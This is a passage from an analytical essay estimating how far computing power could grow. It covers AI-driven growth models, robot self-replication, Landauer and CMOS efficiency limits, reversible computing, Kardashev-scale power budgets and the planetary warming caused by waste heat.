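Automated research matters for computing power because it could supply the growing research effort needed to keep improving chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself. Its estimates are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of higher output paying for more research. In its simulation,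 fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. No economy can do that, so the result shows only that the feedback in the model is stronger than its diminishing returns.

### Robots that build robots

More AI workers do not by themselves produce more chip factories or power stations. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how physical production could accelerate in three stages.

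In the first, AI directs human workers. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average ones, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. People who lose office jobs to AI could also move into manual work. Forethought estimates that these changes together would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways:

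- American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought prints billions, which does not affect the ratio). At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and in a year or less with AI directing the work.
- A robot that works day and night could do the work of six labourers who earn $40,000 each. It would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design shortens it again to a year or less.

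The first method assumes that factories could switch from making food, fuel and medicines to making more factories. Neither method includes every kind of equipment that the robots would need, and Forethought acknowledges that the slowest kind could hold back the rest. For this reason, it gives a likely doubling time of a few years in one appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years.

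Production would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the middle of that range, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three a year and a half. Thirty doublings, or nine orders of magnitude, would take just under six years.

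In the third stage, very small machines build almost anything. Forethought estimates how fast they could multiply by comparing them with animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complex machines might eventually do the same. These animals show that it is physically possible for something with a brain to reproduce that fast, but they don't have to manufacture computer chips, as the machines would.

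### Bottlenecks, scarce inputs and delays

Many economists think a few hard tasks will hold back growth even after machines have taken over most of the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In their model, every task is essential, and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest one. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American productivity between 1950 and 2023 came from giving more tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do. If automation across the whole economy continues as it has, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. The paper is a draft, and its record of which tasks were automated comes from asking ChatGPT.

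Jones illustrates the effect of weak links with computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth meanwhile stayed at around 2%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

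Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to this one assumption. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti put the arrival of automation too late. Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, while the blog's author expects at least 30%.

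Erdil and Besiroglu use similar mathematics to argue for explosive growth. If people must still do a fraction f of all tasks and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is negative and measures how badly tasks substitute for one another. If people still do a tenth of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold; if they do a quarter and ρ is −2, it rises eightfold. Either increase could make growth explosive for a time if it came quickly. However, each would happen only once and would contribute one or two orders of magnitude towards closing a compute gap.

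Weak links matter less for computing power than for the economy as a whole, because computing power is limited only by those in making and powering chips. A shortage of human nurses or judges would limit growth in total output but not the number of chips. In Jones's example, computing power grew by eight orders of magnitude while the economy grew at 2% a year. If robots made chips and power stations very cheap while the rest of the economy barely grew, the gain would appear in the money identity as better price-performance.

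Land and energy could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the world could use roughly 1,000 times as much energy before it used as much as arrives in sunlight, and could build on roughly 100 times as much land. They conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold even if nothing became more efficient. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years.

This is a good answer to the claim that explosive growth can never begin. It does not help much with a gap of 11 orders of magnitude, because growth that stops after two or three leaves most of the gap open. Forethought's limit is higher for computing, since it allows robots to use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10^16 watts. If all that power went to chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, they would perform 4 × 10^35 FLOP a year, which is still more than five orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor.

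Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* goes further and argues that the energy needed for computing rules out explosive growth. The essay is right that computation is physical and that more efficient machines often lead people to use more energy in total. But it never calculates how far growth could go before energy limited it, so it cannot show that the limit comes before 30% growth.

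Construction delays matter little to a project that lasts a century, but they could slow explosive growth. The economy would have to add capital fast enough to support 30% growth, roughly twice the 15% that China managed in its best years. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investment delays of a few years reduce the growth rate only slightly. Slow automation could matter more. If output took 80 years to rise by four orders of magnitude, it would grow 12% a year, which is not explosive by their definition. That rise would still close more than a third of the gap to the evolution anchor, so a project with a long deadline can gain a great deal from slower growth.

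The economic evidence gives little sign that explosive growth is near. Davidson cites a study in which Nordhaus applied seven tests to American data up to 2014. Five were evidence against explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it might arrive around 2100. Davidson's main argument is that explosive growth this century has a probability of more than 10%, although he estimates about 30% in an appendix. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even. In an earlier survey, economists expected income per person to grow 2.1% a year until 2100, but the survey did not ask them to consider advanced AI.

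### Why exponential growth must end

Even moderate growth leads to absurd results if it lasts long enough. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing at 2% a year would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size within 250 years. Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually slow, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in a collapse.

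The number of atoms is a very loose limit on the growth needed here. Closing the gap to the evolution anchor at today's price-performance would require an economy about 10^11 times its present size, which 2% growth would produce in about 1,270 years. Energy is a much tighter limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows 2.3% a year and equals the sun's entire output within 1,400 years. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* predicts that growth in energy use on Earth will end within a century or two, because the waste heat would otherwise become intolerable.

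Some readers replied to Karnofsky that value can grow without using more matter or energy. A better song may need no more materials than a worse one, and people might come to value new experiences far more than anything that exists today. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts that it could continue for thousands of years. He imagines a person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is worth as much as the world's present yearly output. Annual growth of 2% would surpass that total in a little over 9,000 years.

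A FLOP needs a machine and energy however much people value the result, so we do not need to settle the debate over value here. Suppose output became 10^11 times more valuable through better songs and experiences while the energy supply stayed the same. People would have far more money to spend on the same electricity, and its price would rise until FLOP per dollar had fallen enough to cancel most of the gain. Output in the money identity would be enormous, but the amount of compute would hardly change.

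## Physical theory of how efficient hardware can become

In 1946 ENIAC used about 300 joules per operation. The computing equipment in Colossus 2 performs about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16-bit precision, so energy efficiency has risen by more than 14 orders of magnitude in 80 years. Ordinary chips cannot improve that much again, because thermodynamics limits them to at most about seven more orders of magnitude. The best estimate for the current type of transistor is that it can improve by little more than two.

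### Why erasing a bit costs energy

When a computer adds 2 and 2, it keeps the 4 and discards the inputs. Nobody can tell from the 4 whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3, an example that comes from Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). The computer has lost information, and Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why the loss must produce heat. The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. When a circuit resets a bit to 0, the difference between an old 0 and an old 1 therefore has to survive somewhere. If it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of molecules, and their entropy (a measure of disorder) rises by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At temperature T, that releases heat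 of at least:

E = kT ln 2

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Experimenters have since approached or reached the limit with superconducting loops, single-molecule magnets and microscopic beads held by laser light.

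Converting a limit on bit erasures into a limit on arithmetic requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) argues that an 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one. Adding a little for intermediate steps brings the total to ten bits, which gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought uses 10^13 FLOP/J for current chips, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. That figure is high for a working data centre. Colossus 2 achieves about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 8 bits, which leaves room for about seven orders of magnitude.

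Ten erasures is also close to the minimum, and a real circuit erases more because it discards many intermediate results. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. The number grows with the square of the number of digits. The table shows the ceiling at 300 kelvin for two cases, one in which an operation erases only the bits lost from its inputs and one in which each transistor that switches in a simple multiplier erases one bit.

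| Precision | Bits lost from inputs | Ceiling, FLOP/J | Switches in a simple multiplier | Ceiling, FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4 | 8.7 × 10^19 | 30 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 4.4 × 10^19 | 120 | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit | 16 | 2.2 × 10^19 | 480 | 7.3 × 10^17 |

At 16-bit precision, Colossus 2 is 7.3 orders of magnitude below the higher ceiling and 5.8 below the lower one. Using fewer bits per number raises the higher ceiling, but it speeds up today's chips by about the same factor, so the gap hardly changes. With 1,000 erasures per operation, the most that Erdil allowed for evolution, that gap falls to 5.5 orders of magnitude at 16 bits.

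### The limit for ordinary chips

Almost all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistors, which store a bit as electric charge and lose the energy of that charge when they switch. They cannot work at the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping bits that take so little energy to change. Processors also have to send signals along wires, which, together with their amplifiers, used 30% to 60% of a chip's energy, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

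Ho and colleagues therefore add two terms:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V^2

The first is the energy of switching transistors, and the second is the energy of charging and discharging wires. For each quantity, they chose a range for the best CMOS chip that anyone could build, working on 4-bit numbers:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, for reliability |
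| N, switches per operation, each charging one wire | 30 to 3,000 | from a bare multiplier to one with ten times the circuitry and few idle parts |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | from a tenth of today's value to today's value |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing of future transistors |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | today's chips use about 0.7 |

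Voltage matters most in the wiring term because it is squared. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the wires' energy use 49-fold. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain. Capacitance (the charge a wire takes up per volt) has hardly changed in 15 years. The H100 provides some support for the range for N, because its transistor count and speed imply about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a simple multiplier needs, even if only a third of the chip does this work.

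Ho and colleagues combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks a random value for every quantity, with each factor of ten in a range equally likely, calculates the operations per joule, and repeats this many times. Nobody knows how capacitance, wire length and voltage depend on one another, so the program also tries different correlations between them, which widens the spread of the results. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

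As a rough check, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP for transistors and 5.5 × 10^-17 for wires, which together give 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The simulated mean is about half that, as one would expect, because a large draw for either term makes the total energy large, however small the other term is. The paper's table understates the best case for wires by a factor of ten, and the correct value is 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J.

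If energy grows with the square of the number of digits, the limit at 16-bit precision is lower by a factor of 16, at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. The H100 chip achieves 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, so efficiency could improve 207-fold, or by 2.3 orders of magnitude. The simulation's standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the likely range is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

The conversion to 16 bits is doubtful, because halving the number of bits has usually doubled the speed of actual chips, not quadrupled it. If the limit also only doubled, the possible improvement at 16 bits would be about 840-fold. Comparing chips with the limit at 4 bits avoids this problem. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the peak efficiency of Nvidia's new R200 at about 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 190-fold improvement. A factor of about 200 is therefore a reasonable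 central estimate.

The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain over the H100, which came out in 2022, would take until about 2043. Improvements in manufacturing alone would be slower. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that a chip-making process IBM announced in June 2026 is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the company's 2021 process. Ten improvements of that size would multiply efficiency by about 200, but at five years each they would take half a century. The rest of the present pace has to come from better chip design.

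The model leaves out analogue, optical, reversible and in-memory computing. The human brain shows that some other designs can at least rival the CMOS limit. It runs on 20 watts and performs between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, based on Sharma's range of estimates for its speed.

### Colder machines

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, called the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature, so it is 100 times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300. But on Earth, refrigeration takes at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. Even an ideal refrigerator needs Q × (T_s − T) / T of work to move heat Q from a machine at temperature T to surroundings at temperature T_s.

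 Adding the heat itself gives the total energy:

Q + Q × (T_s − T) / T = Q × T_s / T

If Q is the Landauer minimum, kT ln 2, the total is kT_s ln 2, exactly what the erasure would have cost without cooling.

Real refrigerators are less efficient than the ideal. According to *The resource cost of large scale quantum computing* (2021), the plant that cools equipment to 4 kelvin at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reaches about 30% of the ideal efficiency. It therefore needs almost 250 watts to remove one watt of heat. Cooling ordinary CMOS transistors saves little energy, since they use nearly the same amount at any temperature where they work, as *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019) explains.

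Moderate cooling might improve overall efficiency if engineers redesigned the chips for lower voltages. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) mentions an American military research programme that aims for 25 times the performance per watt at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. If that target excludes the energy used for cooling, a refrigerator at 30% of ideal efficiency would reduce the net gain to a little over twofold.

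Memory designed for very low temperatures can come close to the Landauer limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) stored a bit using a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a superconducting film that can rest in either of two neighbouring positions. They pushed the vortex back and forth at 4.2 kelvin and measured the work from how its movement lagged behind the force. When they pushed slowly, the work fell below the Landauer limit, but the vortex was then hopping at random and could not have stored anything. Moving the vortex steadily back and forth does not erase the bit, so they also simulated an erasure. It took about five times the limit at 150,000 cycles a second, and they expect about ten times at 250 million.

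Ten times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is 4 × 10^-22 joules. Cooling with a refrigerator as efficient as CERN's raises the total to about 10^-19 joules, which is within the range that Ho and colleagues give for the best ordinary transistors. So even excellent cold memory would not clearly save energy on Earth.

Machines in space could use surroundings that are already cold. *Slysh haloes* (2026) estimates that the surroundings are below 93 kelvin beyond about nine times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and below 9.3 kelvin beyond 900 times that distance. Running at 9.3 kelvin instead of 300 kelvin lowers the Landauer limit 32-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. But a surface at 9.3 kelvin radiates about a million times less heat per square metre than one at 300 kelvin, so the machine would need enormous radiators.

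### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasure. If a computer could always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, thermodynamics would set no minimum energy per operation. Landauer considered such a machine and gave up on it, because a record of every step would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem by having the machine run the calculation forwards, copy the answer, then run the calculation backwards to return all the other bits to their starting values.

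Running everything twice doubles the time. Bennett later found ways to trade time against memory, but converting an arbitrary program can still require much more of one or the other. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that early general methods squared the memory a program needed or made its running time grow exponentially, depending on the model of computation.

Avoiding erasure saves little energy unless the circuits also recover the energy of their charges. Adiabatic circuits do this by raising and lowering voltages gradually and returning most of the energy to the power supply. They lose less energy the slower they run. At half the speed, a chip uses about a quarter of the power, so two slow chips do the work of one fast chip with half the electricity, as Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples. By the same rule, a thousandfold gain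 in efficiency takes a thousand times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

*Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (2021) finds that a fully parallel computer can meet a deadline while working close to the Landauer limit, whereas a serial one needs more energy per operation as the problem grows. A simulation of evolution could run many animals in parallel, but the generations would have to run in sequence. Some superconducting designs might avoid the extra energy that faster computing usually needs. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) reports simulations in which such designs swapped bits at gigahertz rates using less than the Landauer energy. This does not violate the Landauer limit, because the limit applies to erasing information and a swap erases none.

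Errors set a separate minimum on energy use, because correcting an error means erasing the record of it. If one operation in 10^10 goes wrong, error correction dissipates at least 10^-10 of the Landauer energy per operation. For electronics that rarely fail, this minimum is far too low to matter.

The main obstacle is engineering. By DeBenedictis's count, about a dozen programmes have made adiabatic test chips, and none has led to a commercial product. He mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between cycles, because they lose too much of it. He proposes replacing them with a layer of superconducting material. One layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but converting Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

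Vaire has come closest to a useful device. Its Ice River chip, which it tested in August 2025, used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip contains only simple circuits such as adders and was made with an old manufacturing process. *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (Peddie, April 2026) still described the company's work as proof of concept. A 30% saving is 0.15 orders of magnitude. It shows that energy recovery works on a real chip, but it is weak evidence about whether a large processor could gain a factor of 1,000.

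### Bounds from quantum mechanics and gravity

Even a perfectly reversible computer has a maximum speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits a system with average energy E to at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. E is the energy the machine contains, not the energy it uses up. The limit is extremely loose. A machine needs only 1.7 × 10^-19 joules to take 10^15 steps per second, as many as an H100's operations, and a very good transistor uses about that much energy to switch once.

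Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Converting all its mass into usable energy would provide 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The computer could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, but its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in 10^10 produced an error, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

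The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. For a one-kilogram computer ten centimetres across, the limit is about 10^42 bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate for his machine. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's maximum speed by three orders of magnitude for parallel work and nine for serial work. That would still allow at least 10^41 operations per second.

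No realistic plan comes near these bounds, because heat limits the hardware first. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at 300 kelvin, that kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

### When energy limits the price of computing

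Electricity still costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it runs, so energy efficiency does not yet limit the price of computing. Chips could stop getting cheaper long before they reach any physical limit, for instance if the cost of each new generation of factories rose in proportion to its output. They could also keep getting cheaper after efficiency stalled, if makers accepted lower profits or spread the cost of a factory over more years of production. Owners would also have less reason to replace their chips, and hardware that ran for 15 years instead of five would deliver three times as much computation per dollar of purchase price.

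The cost of electricity limits all these savings. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 4.5 × 10^7 joules. The table shows how many FLOP that much energy would yield at 16-bit precision if the hardware were free. For comparison, a dollar spent on New Carlisle's hardware yields 3 × 10^18 FLOP over five years.

| Energy efficiency | FLOP/J | FLOP per dollar | Gain in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
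| Colossus 2 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^19 | 1.3 |
| CMOS limit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.6 |
| Landauer limit, simple multiplier | 7.3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^25 | 7.0 |
| Landauer limit, fewest erasures | 2.2 × 10^19 | 10^27 | 8.5 |

If price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year, it would take 28 years to achieve the 3.6 orders of magnitude of improvement that the CMOS limit allows. The earlier estimate that hardware would take 85 years to close the gap to the evolution anchor therefore assumes a successor to CMOS or far cheaper electricity. Even if chips were free and ran at the CMOS limit, the electricity for 10^41 FLOP would cost about $8 × 10^18, or nearly 60,000 years of today's world output.

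Reversible chips could lower the floor, but only when hardware is cheap. Suppose a chip costs H and its electricity at full speed costs E. Running k times slower requires k times as many chips and uses 1/k of the energy, so the same work costs:

H × k + E / k

The cost is lowest when k is the square root of E/H. With today's $50,000 of hardware and $4,000 of electricity, that is less than one, so slowing down would raise the total. If the hardware cost $500, running 2.8 times slower would be best and would cut the total from $4,500 to about $2,800. From then on, the lowest cost is 2 × √(H × E), so a tenfold fall in the price of chips would cut the total only about threefold. The total could keep falling at that rate until leaking current, which wastes more energy the longer each operation takes, cancelled the gain from running slower.

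## Physical theory of how much energy computing could use

The physical ceiling on computing depends on both efficiency and power, and power has more room to grow. Today's AI chips are six to seven orders of magnitude less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, but together they use almost 16 orders of magnitude less power than the Sun gives off.

### From data centres to the Sun

People used about 620 exajoules of energy in 2024, according to Sharma, or an average of 2 × 10^13 watts. Less than a fifth of that was electricity. Data centres used 4.7 × 10^10 watts on average, and the International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1.1 × 10^11 by 2030. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 gigawatts, including cooling. Manufacturers have since sold about 22 million H100-equivalents, which at roughly a kilowatt each bring the total to about 50 gigawatts, or 5 × 10^10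 watts, if all the chips are running.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation has the resources of a planet, Type II those of a star and Type III those of a galaxy. Sharma converts each level into a computing speed:

C = f × P × η

This is the physics identity without the time factor, where P is total power, f is the share used for computing and η is operations per joule. Sharma sets η at 10^12 FLOP/J, close to what Colossus 2 achieves at 16-bit precision. The table applies that efficiency to Sharma's levels and to three other power supplies, assuming all the power goes to computing.

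| Power supply | Watts | FLOP/s at 10^12 FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, autumn 2026 | 5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^22 |
| World electricity | 3.6 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^24 |
| World energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^29 |
| Type II, the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^49 |

Sharma also uses electricity consumption to estimate how much AI computing existed in 2024. Cooling and other overheads take about a quarter of a data centre's power, and AI used perhaps 5% to 30% of the rest. At 10^12 FLOP/J, that gives between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's chip count and growth rate imply about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, which is well inside this range.

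Sharma concludes that energy does not limit machine cognition today, because AI uses so little of it. This is true of present uses, but energy would limit an attempt to repeat evolution. At today's efficiency, even a Type I civilisation would reach only 10^28 FLOP/s, three orders of magnitude below the lowest published estimate of the computing power needed.

The formula can also show that a forecast is impossible. Sharma considers a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and assumes that training runs grow tenfold a year, reaching 3 × 10^35 FLOP in 2035. At 10^12 FLOP/J, the 2035 run would use as much energy as the world now uses in 480 years, so efficiency would have to come close to the Landauer limit within nine years. If runs grew 3.5-fold a year instead, the 2035 run would need only about 4% of the energy the world now uses in a year, even without better chips.

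### Forethought's budget of orders of magnitude

Forethought starts from today's chips instead and estimates how far each factor could rise. Its 2025 note gives the following budget for hardware:

- about 6 orders of magnitude from efficiency near the Landauer limit, of which about 2 are possible with present chip technology;
- about 5 from making more chips and powering them with energy captured on Earth;
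- about 9 more from capturing all the Sun's output.

The five orders of magnitude on Earth combine estimates that AI's share of energy could rise about 100-fold and that solar power could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people now capture. Forethought's headline totals of 23 orders on Earth and 32 with the Sun each include 12 orders from better software, leaving 11 and 20 for physical compute.

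Eleven orders of magnitude is almost exactly the gap between what today's AI chips compute in a year and the evolution anchor. On Forethought's budget, computers on Earth could therefore just complete the anchor's computation in a year, but only with hardware close to the thermodynamic limit.

How reliable is the budget? One test is to calculate the Sun's ceiling in two ways. Scaling up the chip stock gives:

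4 × 10^22 FLOP/s × 10^6 × 10^5 = 4 × 10^33 FLOP/s on Earth

4 × 10^33 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 4 × 10^42 FLOP/s with the Sun

Multiplying the Sun's power by Forethought's own limit for efficiency gives:

3.8 × 10^26 watts × 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J = 1.1 × 10^46 FLOP/s

The direct calculation is about 2,700 times higher, a difference of 3.4 orders of magnitude. It has six causes:

| Cause of the difference | Orders of magnitude |
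|---|---|
| Forethought rounds the gain in power on Earth from 300,000 to 10^5 | 0.48 |
| The Sun gives off 6.3 × 10^9 times Forethought's energy supply on Earth, not 10^9 | 0.80 |
| Forethought rounds the gain in efficiency from 3 × 10^6 to 10^6 | 0.48 |
| The scaled-up chips get a quarter of all power, not the whole | 0.60 |
| The chip stock is in 16-bit operations, the efficiency limit in 8-bit ones | 0.30 |
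| Working data centres achieve about a sixth of the efficiency that Forethought assumes for current chips | 0.77 |
| Total | 3.43 |

Rounding alone accounts for half of the difference. Without it, the scaled-up stock would reach about 2 × 10^44 FLOP/s.

The quarter share needs explaining because Forethought mixes electricity with total energy. It estimates that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, but applies its 3,000-fold increase to all the energy people capture. Raising AI's share 100-fold from that starting point would give it 10% to 30% of electricity, which is only about 2% to 5% of all energy. The error doesn't matter for today's chips, because AI has grown since the estimate. They use 50 gigawatts, or 0.25% of all energy, which is within the range Forethought gave for electricity.

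The same test for Earth, using ordinary chips at the CMOS limit, gives closer results. Scaling up the stock by 10^5 for power and 200 for efficiency gives 8 × 10^29 FLOP/s, while multiplying all the sunlight that reaches Earth by 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J gives 5 × 10^31 FLOP/s. These differ by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Rounding accounts for about 0.5, Forethought's use of only a third of the sunlight for another 0.5, and AI's quarter share for 0.6. Cooling and older chips explain the remaining 0.2.

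### Which estimates of evolution the ceilings cover

The next table combines each power supply with the three efficiency limits at 16-bit precision. Figures are in FLOP/s and assume that the whole supply goes to computing.

| Power supply | CMOS limit | Landauer limit, simple multiplier | Landauer limit, fewest erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | 6 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^32 |
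| Type I, 10^16 watts | 3 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^35 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 5 × 10^31 | 1.2 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^36 |
| The Sun's output | 10^41 | 3 × 10^44 | 8 × 10^45 |

Shulman and Bostrom's published range for repeating evolution in one year runs from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and the corrected low end is 10^34. With ordinary chips, Earth would have to use nearly a fifth of its sunlight for computing to pass the published low end, and it could never reach the corrected one. Chips near the Landauer limit could reach 10^34 FLOP/s on Earth, but not the 10^37 needed for even a very simple model of each individual neuron.

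With the Sun's whole output, ordinary chips could run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which needs about 10^40 FLOP/s. Only the most detailed neuron models, at 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s, would need hardware that operates close to the Landauer limit. Models at the top of that range would also use a large part of the Sun's power.

Running the computation for longer also helps. At the CMOS limit, hardware using 10^16 watts would perform 9 × 10^37 FLOP a year and finish the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor in about 1,100 years.

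These ceilings limit how much computing power money can buy. Today's chips use 5 × 10^10 watts, and raising that to 10^16 watts would be a gain of 5.3 orders of magnitude. If efficiency stopped improving, economic growth and higher spending together could increase computing power on Earth by no more than that, unless computing took more than about 6% of the planet's sunlight or relied on nuclear energy.

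### Waste heat

A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. The Earth can lose extra heat only by radiating more of it into space, and for that it has to be warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from a simple balance between the energy that arrives and the energy that leaves:

ΔT / T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin, and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3.

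Human energy use now adds 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. The formula gives about 0.01 degrees of warming from this energy use. Type I power from nuclear energy would add 20 watts per square metre and warm the planet by almost six degrees. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological models in which rapid warming of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42 degrees of warming, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the Earth could lose its oceans to space.

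The table shows how many years steady growth in energy use would take to reach these levels from today's 2 × 10^13 watts.

| Energy use | Warming | 1% a year | 2% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 watts | 6 degrees | 625 | 314 | 210 |
| 9 × 10^16 watts | 42 degrees | about 845 | about 425 | about 285 |

Balbi and Lingam's main result is that 1% annual growth in energy use would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, around 1800 for the Earth, so more than two centuries have already passed. Actual growth since then has averaged about 2% a year. They quote the Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko, who made a similar argument in 1969, warning that heat from human activity could rival heat from the Sun within 200 years.

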